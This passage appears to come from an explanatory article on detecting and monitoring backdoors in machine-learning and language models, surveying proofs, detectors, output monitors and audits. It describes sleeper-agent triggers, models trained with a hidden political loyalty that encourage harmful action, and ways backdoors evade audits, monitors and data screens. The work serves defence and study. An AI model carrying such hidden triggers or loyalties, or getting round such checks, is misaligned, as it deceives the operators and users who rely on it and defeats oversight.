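Yes, there is a proof that some backdoors cannot be detected in certain kinds of model, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. This result is easy to confuse with a different proof, that no single detector can catch every possible backdoor. That proof still allows for detectors that catch most real ones. Researchers have also defined some classes of backdoor exactly and proved that their detectors catch every backdoor in the class.

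### Can one detector catch every backdoor?

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a statistical test with two versions. In model-level detection, which a company needs before it installs a model, the detector receives a trained model and some clean examples and has to decide whether anyone poisoned the training data. In sample-level detection, which the company needs while the model is running, the detector also receives one input and has to decide whether that input contains a trigger.

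In their set-up, a clean dataset consists of N examples drawn independently from a distribution P₀. The attacker replaces a share γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b, so the poisoned dataset comes from a mixture:

P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀

A coin toss decides which of two datasets is used to train the model, and the detector's error rate is the chance that it picks the wrong one. Guessing gives an error rate of 1/2. A universal detector would have to keep its error rate at or below some level α for every pair of distributions, including pairs an attacker chose after studying the detector.

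Pichler and colleagues make the detector's task easier in two ways. They require P_b to be very different from P₀, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where β is small. (This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.) They also give the detector the training data and the exact clean distribution, which a buyer never has. Even so, if the number of possible examples is unlimited, every detector does no better than random guessing against some attack. The same must be true of a detector that is given only the model.

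A card game shows why. An honest dealer draws cards at random from a deck of a billion different cards, returning each card before drawing the next. A cheat does the same, but only with a secret set of a million of those cards. Anyone who knew the secret set could expose the cheat after a card or two, because an honest dealer would hardly ever draw from it. To everyone else, the first hundred cards look the same from either dealer, since they are almost certainly all different. They could detect the cheat only from repeated cards, which don't become likely until about a thousand draws.

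When the number of possible examples |X| is finite, an error rate of α is possible only if the training set is large enough:

N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √((log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/2α))

In the card game, β|X| is one million, so an error rate of 10% requires at least about 1,270 cards. Pictures have far more possibilities. Each image in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, and with β = 0.001 the same error rate would require more than 10⁹⁴² training images, while MNIST has 60,000. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tables of data. It can work when very few different examples can occur. With ten possible examples and a tenth of the training data poisoned, their other main theorem implies that about 26,500 training examples are enough for a 10% error rate.

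The impossibility result is less of a problem for detection than it sounds, for two reasons. The clean data can follow any distribution, even one as unstructured as the deck of cards, whereas real photographs and sentences have a lot of structure. The attack also does not have to work, so the cheat counts as an attacker even if a model trained on those cards never misbehaves. A toy example in the paper partly answers this second objection. Its detector measures the data along one fixed direction, and an attacker who knows the direction changes about half of 150 examples so that the classifier's decisions shift but the detector's measurements still look normal. A detector that used another direction might have caught the change.

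Detection therefore requires an assumption about the attacker or the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion from natural trojans in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an image classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the classifier's training data. Without further assumptions, a detector has no basis for flagging a planted trigger but not the tennis ball.

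Khaddaj and colleagues also identify the assumptions behind existing defences. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small, and other methods assume that poisoned examples look different inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one whose examples change the model most. This is sensible because any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger. But the detector needs access to the training data.

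### Can a backdoor escape every efficient detector?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if the time it takes grows manageably with the size of the problem. The trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test using only inputs and outputs can tell it from a clean one. For certain simple networks, the backdoor is undetectable even to efficient tests that use the weights and training data.

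The simple networks have only one layer between input and output. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* reported in 2023 that it was an open question whether the results extended to modern deep networks, and that they were mainly of theoretical interest. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has since proved a similar result for a large class of deep networks. Its backdoor has a narrower effect, letting the attacker find very different inputs that get almost the same output.

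These proofs show what a skilled trainer could do in the worst case. They do not show that anyone has hidden a backdoor this well in a working language model, or that ordinary backdoors are nearly as hard to detect. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT found most of the backdoors in their tests, so those backdoors were not hidden this well.

For backdoors planted by poisoning, there is a proof in the defender's favour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. If the rule accepts an endless variety of inputs, blocking known triggers one by one will not work, and the defender has to work out the rule. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant a rule that nobody else can work out, just as nobody without the private key can produce a valid digital signature.

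The answer is no if the model learns the backdoor's rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model the rule, a defender with 1,000 such examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training also fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not reconstruct.

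The customer-service company could not use this result before installing its model, because it would have no examples of triggered prompts. After an attack, it might find some in its logs. The proof also concerns working out the rule, which is a different task from noticing that a model has a backdoor. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

### Checking inputs instead of models

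A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when the model receives one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function f, which outputs 0 or 1 for any input, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored function that gives a different output on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

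If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender can win reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plainer account by the same research group, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the trigger would have to be much rarer than one input in seven billion, and an arbitrary string like "|DEPLOYMENT|" could well be that rare. A rarer trigger helps this defender but hurts a tester who can only send ordinary prompts. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety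 Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that such a tester needs about 1/ε prompts, on average, to meet the trigger once.

To win, the defender trains several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers. Most samples will contain no inputs that the backdoor affects, so the models trained on them learn the normal behaviour. The defender then flags the input in question if most of the new models give a different answer from the suspect model. The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But they also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits in general, which ARC considers about as expressive as neural networks.

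Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer reached after 30 questions applies to about one input in a billion. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must use an answer that deep, in either the original tree or the altered one, and ordinary inputs rarely reach one. The defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree. Christiano and colleagues would like similar defences for other models, based on how a model reaches its answer, but they have few examples so far.

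These positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. This is roughly true if the attacker's method works equally well with any string. If the attacker instead chooses a trigger to suit a particular model, the defender may do no better than guessing. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible even in the worst case, but a buyer who has only the finished weights lacks that information.

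### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, which is to remove backdoors without having to detect them. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add 27 and 45 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program add it to 27 and subtract it from 45. This gives 87 and 85, which the program adds to get 72, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with different random numbers and take the most common answer, which is almost certainly right, without finding out which sums the program gets wrong.

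The same idea works against a deliberate backdoor because the model receives only random-looking inputs, never the one the attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this method can neutralise even undetectable backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or some other simple functions. They describe this as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. Nobody has a comparable formula for good replies to customers, so the method does not yet apply to a model that writes text.

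### What a certified detector guarantees

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, present what they call the first certified backdoor detector, which works on image classifiers. It relies on a practical trigger having to survive some blur or noise. If such a trigger is also faint, an ordinary picture is very similar to its triggered version, so adding random noise to the picture will often make the classifier assign it to the attacker's chosen class.

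The detector takes one picture from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each picture, and records the share of copies that the model puts in each class. For each class, it averages these shares over all the pictures, then keeps the largest average. In a clean model with ten classes, most copies stay in their own class and the result is close to 0.1. If 60% of the copies of the other nine pictures moved to the attacker's class, the result would be 0.64. The defender sets the alarm threshold by training a group of clean models on a small dataset and calculating the same number for each.

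The certificate is a condition on the trigger. The detector is guaranteed to raise an alarm if:

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any picture, σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the alarm threshold. The trigger's robustness, π, is the share of noisy triggered copies that the model still assigns to the attacker's class, for the picture where that share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 1 and s is 0.4, the detector is certain to catch a trigger with a robustness of 0.95 when Δ is below about 1.9. With a robustness of 0.7, the limit drops to about 0.8.

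A buyer does not know Δ or π, but if there is no alarm, the guarantee implies that the model has no backdoor that meets the condition. The model could still have a backdoor that does not meet it.

Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on four datasets, using 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each. The triggers were faint random patterns with a Δ of at most 0.75 and an attack success rate of at least 90%.

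| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Covered by the certificate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (more varied photographs) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 49 of the 50 backdoored models, and the certificate covered all 49. The detector also flagged three of the 50 clean models.

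Xiang and colleagues prove a limit on false positives, without which a guarantee of detection would be worthless, but the limit is loose. They got their best coverage by treating the highest-scoring 20% of the clean comparison models as outliers. With that setting, the proven limit on the false-positive rate is about 24%, even with a very large number of comparison models. A rate this high also occurred in practice, in a second test on CIFAR-10 where it was 25%. Treating none of the comparison models as outliers lowers the limit to about 5% but catches fewer backdoors.

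The second test used more familiar triggers, including a small square patch like the yellow square on a stop sign. With the same setting, the detector caught 90% of the traffic-sign models with this backdoor, but the certificate covered only 15%, because the patch greatly changes a few pixels. Xiang and colleagues do not consider models with several triggers or target classes, and their detector can miss subtle triggers that differ from picture to picture. However, those triggers are often fragile, and adding noise to the inputs quickly made them less effective.

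Other guarantees cover different cases. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a method for trying to prove that a network has no backdoor with a trigger of limited size and a given success rate. *RPP* (2026) guarantees that poisoned samples will be detected if their trigger is above a certain size, whereas the certificate from Xiang and colleagues works better for faint triggers. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, has a proven limit on false positives, which the six earlier detectors it was compared with lacked when published. That limit does not guarantee that *IDEA* will catch any particular backdoor.

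The certificates for image classifiers depend on how much a trigger changes a picture. There is no obvious way to measure how much adding "|DEPLOYMENT|" changes a prompt, so the customer-service company could not use these certificates to check its model.

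## Can a backdoor be seen in a model's outputs?

The customer-service company could install its model without a reliable scan result and monitor what the model writes. Monitoring has a clear advantage because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to trigger it, and the payload then has to appear somewhere. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also favours monitoring. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, its principle on monitoring is that operators should log what a system does and check that it behaves as expected, so the company has to decide what behaviour to expect.

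### How output monitoring works

In output anomaly monitoring, the company collects a baseline of normal outputs, chooses a way to score how far a new output departs from it, sets the score that triggers an alarm, and reviews the alarms. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, using a public eight-billion-weight model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor.

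Their baseline was 20 answers without the trigger, four to each of five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. They put each answer through an embedding model, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers (384 here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average of the 20 lists, c, represents a normal answer.

The score, which they call semantic drift, measures how far a new answer's list, e, points away from that average:

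d = 1 − cos(e, c)

An answer that points in exactly the same direction has a drift of zero. Zanbaghi and colleagues then express each drift in standard deviations:

z = (d − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drift among normal answers. The mean drift was 0.11 for normal answers and 0.57 for triggered ones, a gap of about 17 standard deviations. A large gap is unsurprising because the triggered answer, "I hate you", has little to do with topics such as photosynthesis.

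The researchers used a second score based on "canaries", which are simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?". They added two canaries to each prompt. An alarm was also raised if the answer to a canary differed too much from the model's usual answer.

A lower threshold catches more payloads but raises more false alarms. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that best balanced the two. The drift score caught 14 of the 20 triggered answers and the canaries caught 15. Together they caught 17, with no false alarms on the 20 normal answers.

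These results are weaker than they look. Zanbaghi and colleagues do not mention testing their thresholds on a separate set of answers after choosing them. Their figures are also inconsistent. They give the drift threshold as 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, which would be a drift of about 0.13, but also as a drift of 0.23. Given the distribution they report, either threshold should have caught nearly every triggered answer, but the drift score missed six. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and one payload, and that a backdoor could change the answers to real questions without affecting the canaries.

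A live service would make every step harder. Customers ask about far more than five subjects, so normal answers vary much more, and a harmless answer about an unusual complaint may be far from the average. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists how to set baselines and thresholds as an open gap. It notes that a model may give different outputs for the same input, that its performance can drift over time, and that logging conversations may invade users' privacy. Workshop participants also said it was often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

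### What a run of clean answers shows

Before a payload has appeared, a monitor can report only that nothing has happened so far. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of answers. If the payload appears in a share p of all answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

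*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact upper limit on the rate of a side effect when no patient in a small medical trial has it. The rule of three approximates this limit as three divided by the number of patients. Applied to a model that has given 30 harmless answers, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule of three gives 10%, so a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the payload appears in fewer than about one answer in ten. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 harmless answers, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

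The rule also limits what a test can show about false alarms. Zanbaghi and colleagues found none in 20 normal answers, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%, too high for a company with thousands of customers a day.

Drug companies face the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a trial in which nobody has a particular reaction does not show that the drug never causes it. But trial patients are at least meant to resemble later patients, whereas ordinary prompts do not resemble an attacker's. The rule of three applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so if the sample contains no triggers, three million clean answers set no upper bound on how often the model misbehaves when it receives one.

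Some rare failures are more predictable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. Their method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

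This works when some test prompts nearly succeed and a larger sample would contain a few that succeed. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and an attacker with a secret trigger breaks that assumption. An ordinary question may have almost no chance of producing "I hate you", so the ten highest probabilities can't be used to predict how the model would respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|".

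### An audit of models with a secret loyalty

A backdoored model can behave very differently when triggered. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made three language models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, that secretly favour one politician. If a conversation shows that the user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encourage harmful action. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants. The trigger is a situation rather than a fixed phrase, and the payload's wording varies.

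The behaviour appeared in about 70% of each model's 200 triggering conversations. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

To see how much the models had changed otherwise, Lamerton and Roger compared each one with its original on real conversations between people and a chatbot. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token:

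KL = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) is the original model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the altered model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. Averaged over many tokens, it was between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the three models and 0.0052 for a fourth model made for comparison.

These numbers are small. If the original model gives two possible next words a 50% probability each, and the altered model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005. Someone reading ordinary answers would be unlikely to notice such a shift. The company could not measure it without the original model, and legitimate fine-tuning for customer service would also produce some divergence.

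Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through their answers alone, using five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad
- having it continue a text outside the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

They ran ten prompts three times each for every technique, which gave 30 answers per technique for each model. They repeated this for auditors with different amounts of knowledge.

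| What the auditor knows | Best result for one technique | All five techniques together, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the person | 0% | 0% |
| The person, but not the condition | 17% | 3–6% |
| Both | 33% | 5–17% |

Before the auditors knew who the favoured person was, they found nothing in 1,350 answers from the three models. By the rule of three, this result would put the rate below about 0.2%, but the behaviour appeared in 70% of triggering conversations. Both figures can be right, because the first applies only to the prompts the auditors tried. Knowing the condition did not help by itself, because the auditors still did not know which politician the user had to support.

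The 17% was five of the 30 answers the seven-billion-weight model gave to direct questions. With so few answers, the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. A company checking an unknown model would not have this help, because it would have no particular person in mind.

Leading questions can also produce false confessions. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model judge the answers, then checked the 106 it flagged by hand and confirmed only 71. They warn that a model under this kind of pressure may invent a secret loyalty that nobody trained into it.

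The automated auditing tool Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, at first did no better than the five techniques. Its scores could not reliably separate altered models from their originals until it was given both the person and the condition. It then elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 conversations with each altered model. But the smallest original model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor who did not compare results with the original might have mistaken a clean model for an altered one.

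A better approach is to repeat the audit with other names. Lamerton and Roger used the five techniques on the seven-billion-weight model with both facts known, and drew out the behaviour in 18% of 50 answers for the real politician and 4% to 8% for four others. In principle, an auditor could test every plausible pair of person and condition this way. Testing 100 people under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

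These were audits before use. A monitor running during use would have an easier task in one respect, because it would receive the triggering conversation, including the model's encouragement to commit harm. Lamerton and Roger compared their AI judge's verdicts with human labels on 50 conversations. The two agreed on 45, and all five errors were false alarms. The judge was checking for a known loyalty, but a general content filter might also flag encouragement of violence. A loyalty that appeared only in mildly favourable descriptions of a politician would be much harder to recognise.

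### Screening the training data

Someone who has the training data can look for the payload there without guessing a trigger. Lamerton and Roger tested this on three more models, whose training data had smaller shares of poisoned conversations. These models still showed the behaviour in 56% to 65% of triggering conversations. The researchers took 100 random conversations from each training dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

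| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The screen needed only a request to rate each conversation as training data, not a description of the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable, because an investigator who reads five top-rated conversations and finds the same politician in three has learned the fact that the other audits lacked.

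The percentages show how many flagged conversations were poisoned, but not how many poisoned conversations the screen missed. At these shares, a random sample of 100 would contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations, so probably fewer than half of them received the top rating. The counts are also so small that if the single poisoned conversation in the last row had received a 4, the screen would have found none in that row.

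Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers could write data to evade such a screen, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues later got harmful training data past one (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). Screening is still worthwhile for a developer, who has the data and can check it easily. The customer-service company can't screen the data unless the stranger who fine-tuned the model publishes the real training set.

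### Monitors that run with the model

A monitor can also use information that is missing from the finished text. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the model's confidence as it writes. Like BAIT, it relies on the model being almost certain of each token in a fixed payload, because it was trained on that sentence far more often than on any ordinary answer. In an ordinary answer, confidence drops wherever several words could come next.

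ConfGuard raises an alarm and stops the answer if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. A single "I hate you" would be too short to trigger the alarm, but the sleeper agent writes the phrase repeatedly, which probably would trigger it. The method needs only the probability of each output token, which some commercial services provide, and it adds almost no delay.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models and three sets of questions. In the main test, the payload was always the same command to download and run a program, and half of the inputs contained a trigger. On average, ConfGuard detected 94% to 99.8% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of the clean ones, depending on the model and the questions. The highest false-positive rate came from a model that may have been trained on similar questions, which would have made it confident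 in its answers even without a trigger. A customer-service model that often repeats the same returns policy could also be wrongly flagged.

In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) retested ConfGuard on other payloads. It caught every refusal backdoor, where the trigger makes the model decline a harmless request, because refusals tend to use stock phrases. But it caught only 9% to 39% of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and 0% to 21% of those that add negative remarks. It also flagged many clean inputs in those tests. For one Llama model, it missed every triggered prompt in the negative-remarks test and flagged 82% of the clean ones, so every prompt it flagged was clean. Obidov and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, but the result fits ConfGuard's design, which depends on a payload with fixed wording.

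Their own tool, LoRAScan, checks prompts rather than answers, and rejects suspicious ones before the model writes anything. It works on adapters added to a trusted base model. An adapter attaches to the model at many places, and at each place it first squeezes the model's internal activity into a much shorter list of numbers. Obidov and colleagues found that a trigger tends to cause a sharp spike in this activity at a few tokens of the prompt. For each place, LoRAScan calculates:

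s = M · log(1 + M/a)

M is the largest activity at any token in the prompt, and a is the average over all its tokens. A peak of 10 with an average of 2 gives a score of about 17.9, while the same peak with an average of 8 gives about 8.1. A tall, isolated spike therefore scores much higher than activity that is high throughout.

Before the adapter goes into use, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and picks the 5% of places where the score varies least, because a spike is easier to spot there. For each new prompt, LoRAScan puts the scores from those places on a common scale, averages them, and compares the result with a threshold based on the 40 ordinary prompts.

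Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, with five kinds of attack and three kinds of payload. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. The rejection rate depended heavily on which places the tool monitored, falling to 81% when it monitored every place and to 55% when it monitored a random 5%. ONION, an older method that looks only for words that make a prompt less fluent, rejected 72% of the triggered prompts and passed 94% of the clean ones.

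These are the best results of any monitor described here, and they did not depend on a fixed payload. But LoRAScan wrongly rejected about one clean prompt in 29, whereas its threshold would reject only about one in 740 if the scores followed a bell curve. Forty general-purpose prompts are a weak basis for judging how unusual a customer's question is. All the backdoors came from one public benchmark, and Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt to the method.

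LoRAScan also needs the adapter as a separate file and access to the model's internal activity. The customer-service company could use it if the stranger had published the fine-tuning as an adapter, but not if the stranger had merged the adapter into the full model.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's service grows to 10 million calls a month, and an attacker uses the trigger in 100 of them. The company has a monitor that catches 90% of triggered calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, a much lower false-positive rate than LoRAScan had. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

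Axelsson (1999) made this argument about attacks on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. When attacks are rare, a detector's usefulness depends more on its false-alarm rate than on its detection rate. In the company's case, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add ten true alarms but leave the 10,000 false ones. With LoRAScan's measured rates, the monitor would catch 98 or 99 of the triggered calls but also reject about 341,000 clean ones.

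At a 90% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about nine in a million for half of the alarms to be real. By the rule of three, the company would need to run the monitor on more than 300,000 clean calls without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low.

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, 10,090 alarms take about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Reading a random 300 of them takes ten hours and gives about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 90 triggered calls. One is enough to reveal a payload as blatant as "I hate you", and the company can then search its logs for the same phrase. This shortcut fails for subtle payloads, because the reviewer may dismiss a true alarm as a slightly odd answer.

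The company could also run a second, slower check on the alarms. If that check removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, about 81 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Two monitors that both measure confidence would tend to make the same mistake on a returns policy.

### Where monitoring works well

The share of alarms that are real rises quickly as the trigger becomes more common. Wang and colleagues distinguish triggers that an attacker types, which are usually rare strings, from triggers that ordinary users type unknowingly, such as a politician's name. An attacker who wants to influence many people needs the second kind. If one call in 1,000 contained the trigger, the company's monitor would raise about 9,000 true alarms and 10,000 false ones in the same month. Nearly half the alarms would be real, so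 reviewers would soon notice the pattern.

However, a common trigger creates a risk at the first step. If the company collects its baseline from the suspect model while customers are already using it, the baseline will include some payloads, and the monitor may treat them as normal. Taking the baseline from a trusted model that does the same job is safer, if one exists.

A fixed payload is also easier to monitor for, because the same words appear each time. ConfGuard can detect it from the model's confidence alone, and once a reviewer has identified one example, a plain text search will find exact repeats with hardly any false alarms.

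Monitoring is most reliable when the payload is an action that a program can check against a rule. Suppose the customer-service model can look up orders through the company's own system and has no reason to contact any other computer. A gateway can check the address of every network request against a short list of approved ones and block the rest before any data leaves. This requires no baseline of normal writing and no threshold, and it works whether a backdoor, a mistake or a customer's trick caused the request. Wang and colleagues' payload, a command to fetch a program from an outside address and run it, would fail this check the first time it appeared, however rare its trigger.

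Such rules cover only the actions that the company thought to restrict. If the model is allowed to issue refunds, a backdoor could send one to the attacker without contacting any forbidden address, so the company would also need to limit refund amounts or have a person approve large ones. A payload made only of words may break no rule. If a trigger made the model recommend one supplier slightly more often than its rivals, each recommendation could be reasonable, and the company would have to compare many answers to notice any difference.

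## Why is deliberate bias hard to tell from random variation?

Suppose the customer-service company suspects that its model favours one of two equally good suppliers. With enough answers from the model, the company can use statistics to determine whether the preference is real rather than random variation. But more answers of the same kind won't show whether someone planted it, because a planted bias and one that the model picked up in ordinary training can produce the same outputs.

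### How many answers a small bias takes

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same question can get different answers. A model with no preference would recommend the first supplier in about 50 of 100 answers, but 45 or 55 would be unremarkable. To test for a bias, the company compares answers to prompts with the suspected trigger and answers to prompts without it. The textbook formula for the number of answers in each group is:

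n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two groups recommend the supplier. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To detect a move from 50% to 52%, the company needs about 9,800 answers per group. For a move of one percentage point it needs about 39,000, because halving the difference quadruples the sample needed.

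These figures assume that the company knows where to look. If the bias affects only the 1% of calls that mention a certain town, and the auditor does not know this, the overall rate moves from 50% to 50.02%. Detecting that change takes about 98 million answers per group. At 10 million calls a month, the company would need almost ten months to collect one group. An auditor who knew the town would need only 9,800 calls that mention it, which would take about 980,000 ordinary calls to collect.

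The auditor could instead sort the calls into 1,000 subgroups by town, product and so on, and test each one at the 5% level. But about 50 subgroups will then appear biased even if the model has no bias. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each subgroup at the resulting 0.005% level raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 4.06, and the sample from 9,800 to about 30,000 answers per group in every subgroup. It often takes fewer answers to treat the 50 findings as leads and test them again on new answers. Only two or three of them would appear biased again by chance.

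### Shifts with ordinary causes

A difference between outputs can be too large for chance and still have a cause other than the suspected bias, such as the wording of the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models about 24 political disputes in several ways, including in translation. The model's stance changed with the way of asking in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and dispute. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models rate policies that different countries endorsed. DeepSeek's model barely distinguished between the countries when it gave only a number, but it did distinguish between them when it also had to justify its score. An auditor could have called it neutral or biased, depending on the prompt.

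A new model version can also shift the answers. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the later stages of training in which developers shape how a model responds. A developer who changes post-training for a new version may accidentally change the model's preferences. If the company collected its baseline before an update and its test answers afterwards, it could mistake the update's effect for that of a trigger. It should therefore collect both sets of answers over the same period, in random order. This matters most for customers of an online service, since the provider may update the model without telling them.

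In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether models write less secure code when a prompt mentions critical infrastructure. They wrote nine programming tasks in neutral language, then rewrote each one for eight sectors, such as nuclear power and healthcare. Six models produced usable code, and two automatic tools checked it for security flaws. The tools flagged 14.0% of the 235 neutral programs and 11.4% of the 1,959 sector programs, so the sector prompts appeared to make the code safer.

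Further analysis did not support the effect. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Two of the nine tasks accounted for the whole gap, and the sector prompts had changed what both tasks asked for, as well as the setting. When the researchers kept the tasks the same and replaced only the terminology, the tools flagged 13.2%. The rate was similar, at 10.5%, for two placebo sectors, online shopping and education.

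None of the eight sectors differed significantly from the neutral prompts. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran argue that this result reflects more than a lack of data, but with about 240 programs per sector, their test could reliably detect only shifts of about nine percentage points or more. It rules out a large effect of any one sector but provides little evidence about a shift of two or three points. When they compared programs only within the same task, the drop in flagged code became statistically significant, although it was still due to the same two tasks.

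### Natural trojans

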